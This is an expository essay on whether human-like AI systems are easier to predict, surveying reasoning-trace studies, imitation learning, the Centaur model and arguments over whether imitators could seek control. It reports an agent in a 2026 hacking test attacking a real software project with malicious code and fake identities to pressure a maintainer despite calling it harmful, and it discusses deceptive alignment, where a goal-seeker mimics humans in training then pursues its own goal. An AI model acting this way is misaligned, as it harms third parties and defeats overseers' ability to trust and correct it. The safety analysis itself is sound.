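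These results give mixed support to cognitive emulation. People could have predicted the comma rule's verdicts if they had been able to read the rule, which supports Conjecture's preference for legible systems. But they could already predict GPT-4o, whose workings are opaque and nothing like a person's, because its verdicts agreed with their own. Human-like output was enough, at least for test posts of the same kind as the practice posts. About 8% of participants got at least 80% right with a theory that was largely or wholly wrong, typically by relying on something that correlated with the real criterion, as retweets do with likes. Participants who relied on retweets in place of likes would have made wrong predictions about posts with many retweets and few likes.

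### Reading a model's reasoning, and asking for its views

The text that reasoning models write while working towards an answer seems to give users a better basis for predicting them than past behaviour does. Whether that text faithfully records the computation is a separate question. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* whether readers can even tell which parts of the text affect what comes later.

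One study examined the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on simple mathematical word problems. The researchers picked a sentence, deleted an earlier one, and had the model write the chosen sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted it as depending on the deleted sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each, choosing which of four earlier sentences the chosen one depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they were shown what the model had written after the deletion. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

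In one of the problems, a man runs several 60-metre sprints a week, and the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The model wrote something else when the researchers removed the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." It still wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters" when they instead removed the sentence that restates the numbers in the problem, which a reader would naturally assume was the source.

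This tests whether people can follow the reasoning from sentence to sentence, and someone who fails it might still predict the final answer. The models solved all of these problems, and a model whose "Hmm" was deleted could well have reached the same total by another path. We also don't know how well readers would do with human reasoning, because no one can run the same test by deleting a thought from a person's mind. Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to supervise a system by reading its working, because the text looked like ordinary human reasoning and readers' usual ways of interpreting such text barely helped.

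Another way to predict what a system will do is to ask what it thinks of the action, but this can go badly, as a case from July 2026 shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had disabled some of the safety filters. One agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that after its first attempts failed, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack did not succeed.

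The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes an investigation that AISI published on 23 October. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. It often agreed that the attack would do harm when asked, but attacked when allowed to continue. It attacked just as often after the researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

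Anyone who had forecast the model's conduct from its answers would have been wrong. Its stated reasons were no better a guide. In its reasoning it often concluded that the target was simulated, which suggests that it would have stopped if it had learned the target was real. Asking the question may have been part of the problem, since it draws attention to harm that the model might not consider while busy with its task. Repeating the situation was more informative than asking about it. When Anthropic restarted the episode from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, according to Kumari, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. But developers can only repeat situations they have thought of. A more human-like system would not necessarily be easier to predict from its answers, as people also do things that they would condemn if asked.

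### How human the reasoning is

Some evidence suggests that problems that are hard for people are also hard for reasoning models. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in 2025, compared the length of a model's written reasoning with the time people needed for the same problems, across four kinds of reasoning. In all four, models wrote longer reasoning when people took longer to respond, both among problems of the same kind and between different kinds of task.

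*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) offers a second, less encouraging comparison. It breaks reasoning down into elements, including ways of organising a problem, operations on it, and control over one's own thinking, and looks for them in models' reasoning and in records of people thinking aloud. The elements predicted correct answers better in humans than in models. If a model's text shows it checking each step, that is weaker evidence that its answer is right than hearing a person do the same.

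The two findings are compatible, because how long a problem takes depends on much more than the method. Suppose one student multiplies 48 by 25 in columns, while another notices that it equals 12 times 100. Both will need longer for 4,837 times 2,596, so their times will rise and fall together. But the first student may forget a carried digit, while the second may divide one number by four and forget to multiply the other. A teacher who knew only their times could predict which problems each would find hard, but not what wrong answers they would give. The second kind of comparison therefore matters more for predicting errors.

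Human-like errors can also appear and then disappear as models improve. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) reports how people and a series of language models answered 150 puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. One puzzle describes a colony that doubles in size every day and takes 60 days to reach full size. Asked when it was half that size, many people say 30 days, but the answer is 59. The earliest and smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting, such as "a lot". Larger ones began to give the tempting answer, as people do, but this tendency disappeared in ChatGPT. Someone who had learned to predict one model by thinking of human mistakes would have needed a different method for its successor.

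### Making a system more human-like

Researchers can train models directly to be more human-like and measure what else changes. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this with image models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. These models turn each picture into a list of numbers, and pictures with similar lists count as similar. Ordinary training gets fine distinctions roughly right, such as those between dog breeds, but handles broad ones poorly. One model placed lizards close to certain plants and fruits, apparently because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

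The researchers began with a public collection of 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people, each of whom had looked at sets of three pictures and picked the odd one out. They used these to adjust one model, the teacher, so that its similarities matched people's. If *s* is the similarity of two pictures, the teacher's probability that *i* and *j* are the closest pair among *i*, *j* and *k* is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}$$

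For example, if the similarities are 2, 0 and 0, the first pair gets a probability of 79% and the others get about 11% each. The adjustment was meant to make the teacher match people's uncertainty as well as their choices, so that it would be unsure where people disagreed. It raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44% to 62%. Because people disagree among themselves, the most any model could reach is about 67%.

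The teacher then labelled ten million new sets of three pictures, far more than people could have labelled. In each set, two pictures came from one group of similar images and the third from another. The researchers then trained student models to reduce the KL divergence between their probabilities and the teacher's, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

To test the students, the team collected new judgements from 473 people. On sets of three broadly different things, one standard image classifier agreed with the majority 36% of the time before the training and 66% after it, where guessing would give 33%. A single participant agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The classifier could exceed that rate because the students had in effect learned the popular answer without individual quirks. The students also tended to be unsure where people were slow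 to answer. On these broad comparisons, the correlation between model uncertainty and human response time rose from at most 0.18 before the training to about 0.5 after it.

The training also made the models more accurate at recognising a category from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photographs that machines misclassify more often than people do, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points.

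Google DeepMind (2025) called the work a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems", but the researchers did not report asking anyone to predict what a model would do. Their closest test used cases where a trained model and an untrained one disagreed, and every participant sided more often with the trained one. A user who assumed that the model would answer as people do would therefore be right more often with the trained model than with the untrained one. It is unknown whether users do assume this, or whether it would help them foresee the remaining errors. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions, so builders may not want a perfect match.

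### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Conjecture's central claim is that people can predict a human-like system better than an equally able system that isn't human-like. No published study appears to test this directly. The feed-ranking experiment comes closest, but it varied whether an algorithm's verdicts agreed with people's, not how the algorithm reasoned. It also didn't measure ability, so it couldn't hold ability equal. A test must do so because making a system more human-like can raise or lower its ability. The image models improved when they became more human-like, but a chess program that copies weak players has to play badly.

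Subtraction would do for a first version. Children who haven't grasped borrowing often take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, and so get 26 for 52 − 38. Researchers could write three programs:

- Program A works column by column and makes this mistake.
- Program B is a neural network trained to reproduce A's answers to two-digit sums, by whatever method it happens to learn.
- Program C is wrong as often as A, but on sums picked out by a rule that no child would follow, such as the remainder when the total of the digits is divided by seven.

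Each participant would watch one program answer some two-digit sums and then predict its answers to new ones, including sums with three digits. The researchers would keep only versions of B and C that got as many of the three-digit sums right as A did. Better predictions for A and B than for C on the two-digit sums would show that human-like output helps. Better predictions for A than for B on the three-digit sums would show that human-like reasoning also helps when people haven't seen the program answer sums of that length. Another group could read the rules behind A and C beforehand. If they then predicted both equally well, legibility would explain how well they did, and the builder of a legible system would have less reason to make it think like a person.

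For systems that don't always give the same answer, participants could state a probability for each possible answer. The researchers could then run the system many times and compute the KL divergence between its actual frequencies and the forecast. If a program gives the right answer 80% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, a forecast of 80% and 20% has a divergence of zero, and a forecast of 50% and 50% has a divergence of about 0.19. This scoring would not penalize participants for randomness that no one could have foreseen.

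The same experiment on a pharmacist's work would be far more informative but far harder, because someone would first have to build two equally able systems and show that only one of them reasons as a pharmacist does.

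## Copying human decisions, and asking when unsure

Suppose a company wants to use imitation learning to make a program drive as one of its drivers does. It needs a long list of situations, such as camera images, each paired with what the driver did next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, calls this form of imitation learning behaviour cloning. Training repeats four steps:

1. Show the imitator a situation from the records.
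2. Read off the probability it gives to each possible action.
3. Compute the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the action the driver actually took.
4. Adjust the imitator's parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

The loss is zero if the imitator gave the driver's action a probability of 100%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.61 if it gave 1%. The average loss is lowest when the imitator's probabilities match the driver's. If the driver brakes 80% of the time in some situation and swerves the other 20%, an imitator with those probabilities has an average loss of 0.50. One that gives even odds averages 0.69, and one that is 99% sure of braking averages 0.93. The excess over 0.50 is the KL divergence between the driver's policy and the imitator's, so reducing the loss brings the two policies closer together.

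### How small errors grow

An imitator with a low loss may still drive badly. The situations in its training records all came from a human's driving, but once it acts for itself, its own actions help determine what it meets next. If it drifts towards the kerb, it sees a view that a careful driver's records hardly contain, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting harm can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate in the situations the demonstrator meets, *T* the number of steps, and *J* the expected total cost of a run, where each step costs at most 1. Then

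$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 over a run of 100 steps, an imitator whose mistakes had no effect on later steps would make 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes per run on average. The bound allows 100² × 0.001 = 10. The imitator can reach this bound if all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step, and if that mistake makes every later step wrong too, the expected number of mistakes is 10% of 100. If the errors are instead spread evenly, so that the imitator has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it makes about 4.9 mistakes per run on average.

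More recordings of good driving may not help, because they show the same situations again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting corrections for the situations the imitator itself gets into. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts with an ordinary cloned policy. This policy acts, and the demonstrator supplies the right action for each situation the policy reached. The researchers add these corrections to the original records, retrain on everything, and repeat.

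They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. An imitator trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, however many laps they added. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of about 1,000 data points, the imitator no longer fell off at all. In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitator often ended up pressed against obstacles, which the demonstrations never showed, and DAgger's corrections taught it how to get free.

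DAgger's guarantee depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. If the imitator's error rate on its own path is ε, the extra cost over *T* steps is at most *uT*ε. For example, if the demonstrator can always recover at a cost of 5, an error rate of 0.001 adds at most 0.5 over 100 steps. When a single mistake is fatal, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with the square of *T*. The imitator also has to make mistakes before anyone can correct them, which is acceptable in a game but not on a public road. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard way to reduce compounding errors.

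Quadratic growth is not inevitable even without corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss described above. They assumed that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and that the imitator's *N* candidate policies include the demonstrator's. For a task that ends in success or failure, their results imply that after *n* recorded runs, with probability 1 − δ, the imitator's success rate falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

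$$\frac{8\,\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 13 percentage points, and it does not include the length of the task.

A human demonstrator is unlikely to match any candidate exactly, if only because people sense more than a robot's cameras do. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) offers some evidence that this mismatch matters. In its experiments, cloned policies did worse as tasks got longer, while policies trained with DAgger declined less. Earlier tests in which the demonstrator was among the candidates had shown little effect of task length, so the paper suggests that the mismatch matters more than a shortage of recordings.

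Human demonstrators also make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered a demonstrator who takes a random wrong action on a fraction η of steps, and asked how many recordings an imitator needs to perform as well as that demonstrator would without the mistakes. The number grows in proportion to (1 − η)<sup>−(*T*+2)</sup>, where *T* is the number of steps in the task. For 100 steps, this factor is about 2.8 if the demonstrator errs 1% of the time and about 46,000 if they err 10% of the time. If the imitator can ask what the demonstrator would do in the situations it reaches itself, the number no longer grows exponentially with the length of the task. A builder who wants to copy the mistakes too, as Conjecture's replacement test arguably requires, avoids the problem because the recordings already show the behaviour to be copied.

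### Weighing many models of one person

Behaviour cloning produces a single best guess about the demonstrator, whereas a Bayesian imitator keeps many candidate models and weights each by its plausibility. The weights before any evidence are called the prior. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. To predict the next action, it takes the weighted average of the models' probabilities.

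Suppose two models predict what a driver does when an obstacle appears. Model A assigns a probability of 0.8 to braking and 0.2 to swerving, model B assigns 0.6 and 0.4, and they start with equal weight. The driver meets two obstacles and brakes both times. Model A gave that a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and model B gave it 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so their weights are now 0.64 and 0.36. The weighted average probability of braking next time is 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.6, or about 0.73.

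Averaging the models works well for prediction, but sampling actions from the average is risky. If a third model with 1% of the weight predicts with certainty that the driver will accelerate into the obstacle, an imitator that samples its actions this way will accelerate once in a hundred times, even if the driver never would.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that avoids this by asking the demonstrator for help. At every step it does the following:

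1. Rank the models by current weight, *w*₁ being the largest. Keep the *n*th model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the first *n*, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the probability left over, let the demonstrator choose the action.
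4. If the demonstrator chose, update the weights. The imitator's own choices leave them unchanged, since they are no evidence about the demonstrator.

In symbols, if *K* is the set of kept models, the imitator takes action *a* on its own with probability *p*(*a*) and asks with probability θ, where

$$p(a)=\min_{\pi\in K}\pi(a),\qquad \theta = 1-\sum_a p(a)$$

With both driving models kept, the results are:

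| | Brake | Swerve | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Weighted average | 0.73 | 0.27 | |
| Imitator that asks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If model A is correct, the car swerves with a total probability of 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, including the times when the driver is asked and chooses to swerve, which is 1.2 times the driver's own rate. In general, as long as the correct model is among those kept, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator were in charge. An action the demonstrator would never take still has a probability of zero, so the model that predicts acceleration can cause the imitator to ask but can't cause it to accelerate.

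The imitator asks because its models' predictions differ, not because the demonstrator is unpredictable. If both models gave braking and swerving even odds, it would pick one at random without asking. With a single cloned network, a probability of 0.7 for braking doesn't show whether drivers vary or the network was trained on too few of them.

Cohen and colleagues tested the design on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each client, four features of the restaurant, such as whether it has a Michelin star, each have a probability of one third, two thirds or 1. This gives 3¹² (about half a million) possible models of the agent. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. A client wants a recommendation on three steps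 in eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of recommendations.

### What the theorems guarantee

Most theory about imitation assumes that training can restart after a failure. Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees for a system that starts out knowing nothing about the demonstrator and has only one life, like a driver with one car. Write *w* for the correct model's prior weight and |*A*| for the number of possible actions. They proved that the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

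$$s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

An infinite sum can stay finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop. They also proved that, with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, the correct model always remains among those the imitator keeps. If it does, the imitator's own choices come to match the demonstrator's.

The safety theorem concerns any bad event in the first *t* steps. Let *p* be its probability if the demonstrator acted throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the correct model stays among those kept is at most

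$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

The bound approaches zero as *p* does. The theorem covers any event the demonstrator would almost never cause, so nobody has to list the bad events in advance or say how bad they are.

But the bound shrinks extremely slowly. Each step can multiply an event's probability by up to 1 + θ, so if θ stayed at 0.2 for 100 steps, an event could become 83 million times as likely. The proof implies that the bound falls below 1, and so becomes informative, only when *p* is less than e to the power −(*t*²*s*)<sup>1/3</sup>. For the travel agency, where α was 10⁻¹⁴, *s* is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight. After 32,768 steps, *p* would have to be below e to the power −6 × 10¹⁹, which for practical purposes is zero. The limit on how often the imitator asks is equally loose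 there, since it far exceeds the number of steps in the simulation. The imitator did much better than the theorems guarantee, and the most useful part of the guarantee is probably the simplest, that the imitator won't do things the demonstrator would never do.

The theorems also rest on demanding assumptions. The candidates must include an exactly correct model of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The builders must set α well below that model's prior weight without knowing that weight. The safety theorem also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The demonstrator must be available at every step, but a passenger who has to choose between braking and swerving may not answer in time. Even if all these assumptions hold, the imitator is only about as safe as the demonstrator. Whether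 one of the leading models could have hidden goals is a separate dispute.

To be reasonably sure of including the correct model, a builder could admit every program that computes a policy. The resulting imitator would be uncomputable, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever produce an answer. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest admitting only programs whose running time grows in proportion to the length of their input. This makes the imitator computable but, by their own account, only marginally more practical. The idea of using the most cautious of the leading models comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). Cohen and Hutter likewise present intractability as the tradeoff for their guarantees, and they hope that workable approximations will preserve those guarantees.

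One practical approximation is to train several imitators and ask the demonstrator when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which this made imitators more robust. But the approximation loses the guarantee, because networks trained on the same records can agree on a wrong answer.

### Centaur

Cohen and colleagues' theory concerns one demonstrator, whereas *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a model that imitates people in general. The researchers rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants. Many of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers left the parameters of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, unchanged. They added new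 parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number and trained these to predict the participants' choices. Only the choices counted towards the loss, so Centaur was not learning to reproduce the instructions.

The training used 90% of the participants, and the researchers tested Centaur on the rest. They also tried it on experiments that differed from those in the training data. They compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The average losses were as follows, with lower figures being better:

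| | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. On logical reasoning, which was missing from the training data, Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of only about 19%. This was better than Llama, but still a poor guide to what people would answer. Centaur's uncertainty also predicted how long people took to respond better than Llama's did.

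In these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and could see all the participant's actual earlier choices. An imitator that acts for itself has only its own earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) show how much this can matter in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 turns, and then the other does. People usually stick with the better machine and change machines some turns after the payouts switch. A crude model that nearly always repeats the last choice will predict almost all of a person's turns correctly, but when it plays by itself, it will tend to stay with the first machine long after the switch.

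Centaur had a milder form of the same problem. It predicted choices in simulated data for this task better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted less well to the switch, and in some runs not at all. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the player must discover an unstated sorting rule that changes without warning, it made considerably more errors than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, and reached a more favourable conclusion. In one slot-machine task, it scored an average of 54.1 compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues examined the same task and found that Centaur did not adjust its exploration to the number of turns left as people do. The two groups measured different things, and an imitator can match people's average score without matching their pattern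 of choices. The pattern matters more for predicting what a system will do over a long task.

### Matching choices without matching thought

Other critics question how Centaur makes its predictions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which it had done best. When they removed the instructions, Centaur still predicted choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. On two, it did so even when they left only the sequence of choices. It performed best with the full text, so it made some use of the context. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies heavily on superficial patterns, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, a preprint by Xie and Zhu that they cite, had found a similar result after removing only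 the crucial part of the instructions.

Liu and Ding's remaining test is less convincing. They replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the letter J, and when Centaur kept predicting the participants' real choices, they took this as a failure to follow instructions. But Centaur was trained to predict participants' choices, not to follow instructions, and the text still contained the earlier choices of a participant who was plainly not following the order. A person asked to guess the next choice would probably ignore the order too. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the critics had not refuted the broader research programme but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

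Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that human-like choices don't establish human-like thought. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so the match is expected, and many different mechanisms could produce it. When Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's main tasks, without training them on it, those models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Binz and colleagues had also reported that Centaur's internal activity predicts brain scans better than Llama's does. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that the internal activity of models without Centaur's training can also agree closely with brain scans, and that such a correlation doesn't establish a shared process.

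This criticism matters more for cognitive emulation than for psychologists who only want a simulated participant, because Centaur, like Maia, provides evidence only about outputs. Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur did as well as Llama on standard machine-learning benchmarks, so learning to predict people's choices, including their mistakes, had not removed the abilities it started with.

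*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that recent versions of Centaur can generate data for any experiment expressible in language, and that the results are often hard to tell from human behaviour. It also describes adding details about a simulated participant, such as age or psychiatric symptoms. It nevertheless recommends continually checking any such simulator against new human data.

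An opaque imitator can also help researchers find a readable one. In one experiment, participants chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this scored 181.7 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well, and found that people had preferred the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When they replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules, the readable model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

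## Whether a good imitator of humans could still be dangerous

A faithful imitator of people could commit fraud or start fights, because people do. But in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) think an advanced imitator is very unlikely to take control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No person has ever taken control of humanity, and very few would accept everyone's death if they did. A system that did both would be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do. They conclude that predicting such a catastrophe requires an unusually careful argument.

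An imitator can be very accurate on average but occasionally do something no person would. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of being such an error, the average training loss rises by only about 0.000001, but the chance of at least one error in a million actions is 63%. A random error could crash a car, but a takeover would presumably need many coordinated steps, so something inside the imitator would have to produce the errors systematically, in pursuit of a goal. Most arguments that a good imitator could still be dangerous are therefore about how a goal-seeking part could arise inside it.

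### Six opposing arguments

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments, which they named and restated themselves:

- Attention director (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008): accurate prediction requires choosing what to think about, and the part that chooses would seek control of the world's resources in order to predict better.
- Cartesian demon (Paul Christiano, 2016): the imitator might come to believe that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, and so reproduce "mistakes" that those beings inserted for their own benefit.
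- Simplicity of optimality (David Krueger, 2019): "achieve this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this as a person would", so the imitator might learn the simpler rule.
- Character destiny (Gwern Branwen, 2022): the imitator might conclude that it is in a story about an AI taking over the world, and continue the story.
- Rational subroutine (Yudkowsky, 2023): an imitator that can simulate people planning must contain the ability to plan, and might use it to gain control of people.
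- Deceptive alignment (Evan Hubinger and others, 2019): a goal-seeking part might imitate people during training so that training leaves it alone, then pursue its own goal afterwards.

Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct, and Branwen considers his scenario merely plausible enough to discuss. Cohen and Hutter reply to Christiano that the records are more simply explained as coming from Earth than as broadcasts by beings elsewhere that happen to match Earth's records. They reply to Branwen that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author won't either. A rational subroutine that makes plans needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and its plan, even one for a bank robbery, has no effect until something carries it out.

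### A planner without human limits

People plan, so a system that learns to reproduce their decisions will probably learn to plan too. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worried that it would learn a slightly wrong version of human planning. For example, a person may look only a few weeks ahead, or stop caring about a goal once it is met well enough. An imitator might learn to plan without these limits, and could then find it useful to gather resources and prevent interference, whatever its goal. Planning without these limits may also be simpler to describe, and learning methods tend to favour simple explanations.

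The disputed step is whether the training records would correct this mistake. Suppose the unlimited model starts with a million times the weight of the human model because it is simpler. The records then include decisions on which the two models differ, such as someone going home at five with work unfinished. If the human model gives each such decision a probability of 0.5 and the unlimited model gives it 0.1, each decision multiplies the human model's relative weight by five. Nine such decisions outweigh the million-to-one advantage.

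This is essentially Cohen and Hutter's answer. Records of human behaviour contain many examples of moderate effort, and even the most painstaking human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success. They add that being similar to the right explanation doesn't help a wrong one, because training scores each by how well it fits the data. If a small change would improve the fit, an advanced learning method will probably make it.

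The answer is convincing when the records include enough decisions on which the planners differ. The chess imitator Maia, for instance, learned its players' mistakes instead of the best moves. The answer is less convincing when the records are narrow, because if every recorded task takes an afternoon, a planner that looks a year ahead might make nearly the same choices as one that looks a day ahead. A neural network might also learn to plan before it learns the human limits on planning, which would matter if someone deployed it before it had learned those limits.

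Krueger was unsure how serious the problem is, and conceded that small errors in imitation may be harmless. Krueger also suggested restricting the imitator to models that can't plan, but the builder of a CoEm could hardly do that, since human reasoning includes planning.

### A part that decides what to think about

*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses superintelligent systems that answer questions, not imitators. Yudkowsky argues against the common suggestion that such a system would need no goals. He says it "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what to learn, which methods to use and how to improve its own code. In the comments, one reader described a purely passive system that would take in data, update a probability distribution and halt. Another reader objected that forming accurate beliefs is itself a goal, and that more computing power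 would help achieve it.

For example, suppose a program that imitates a driver has a part that chooses which region of the camera image to examine. Examining a pedestrian usually leads to better predictions than examining the sky, so training gives this part something like the goal of predicting accurately. Cohen and Hutter say it would not try to acquire more computers to pursue that goal, because it would have no reason to think its choices could affect anything outside the program.

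They compare two models that the part could have of its own effects. In the simpler one, its choices affect only the rest of the calculation, which ends when the program makes its prediction. In the other, they also affect a physical computer and, through it, the rest of the world. Either model can include the detailed knowledge of the world that the part needs to predict the driver. But the part's choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation before it ended, so the simpler model accounts for all the part's experience, and nothing that happens after the prediction matters to the part's goal.

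Cohen and Hutter argue that the second model is more complex even if a good description of Earth already includes the computer. Such a description covers only what the computer actually does, but a planner must predict what would happen if it chose differently. The second model therefore needs extra rules connecting each possible choice to the computer.

Their reply seems sound for an imitator that learns from a fixed set of records. It is weaker if the imitator's actions determine some of its later training data, as they do in DAgger, because the simpler model may then fail to explain the part's observations. A sufficiently able reasoner could also infer an effect it has never observed, as physicists did when they predicted that an atomic bomb would work before anyone had exploded one. Text about computers and AI would give a language model plenty of material for such an inference. Still,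 training would encourage the inference only if it improved predictions, and the inference would hardly help predict when a driver will brake.

### A goal-seeker that waits

The deceptive alignment argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and four colleagues. According to Cohen and Hutter, its examples concern agents trained by reinforcement learning, so they had to adapt it to imitators. Suppose a network contains a goal-seeking part that can predict that training will alter the network if the output differs from what the person did. It therefore gives the human answer throughout training and pursues its own goal once people start using the system. More training data can't expose it, because its outputs during training are the same as an honest imitator's.

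Cohen and Hutter doubt that the goal-seeker would know there was anything to wait for, since nothing in its experience has to continue past the next change to the network. They also doubt that it could survive training. To imitate people, the network needs another part that works out what a person would do, and all the goal-seeker has to do during training is let that answer through. They write, "A rock could do that." Training should therefore tend to replace the goal-seeker with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. If the two parts share parameters, the goal-seeker should fade, much as a network that could recognise both images and sounds would lose its ability to recognise sounds after long training on images alone.

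How quickly this would happen is uncertain. Let *q* be the weight that the goal-seeker gives to the human answer, and *h* the probability that this answer assigns to what the person actually did. If the goal-seeker's own preferred output assigns that action no probability, the loss is −ln(*qh*). Networks often compute such a weight from a score *z* that can take any value:

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z}=-(1-q)$$

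The pressure on the score is 0.1 at *q* = 0.9 and 100,000 times smaller at *q* = 0.999999. In a network built this way, a goal-seeker that almost never interfered would face very little pressure through this route, although Cohen and Hutter doubt that even a superintelligence could bring the pressure on its parameters close to zero.

Other pressures would remain, because developers often shrink all of a network's parameters slightly at each update, so those that don't reduce the loss gradually approach zero. If each update shrinks parameters by one part in 100,000, an unused parameter falls to 37% of its original size after 100,000 updates and to less than 0.01% after a million.

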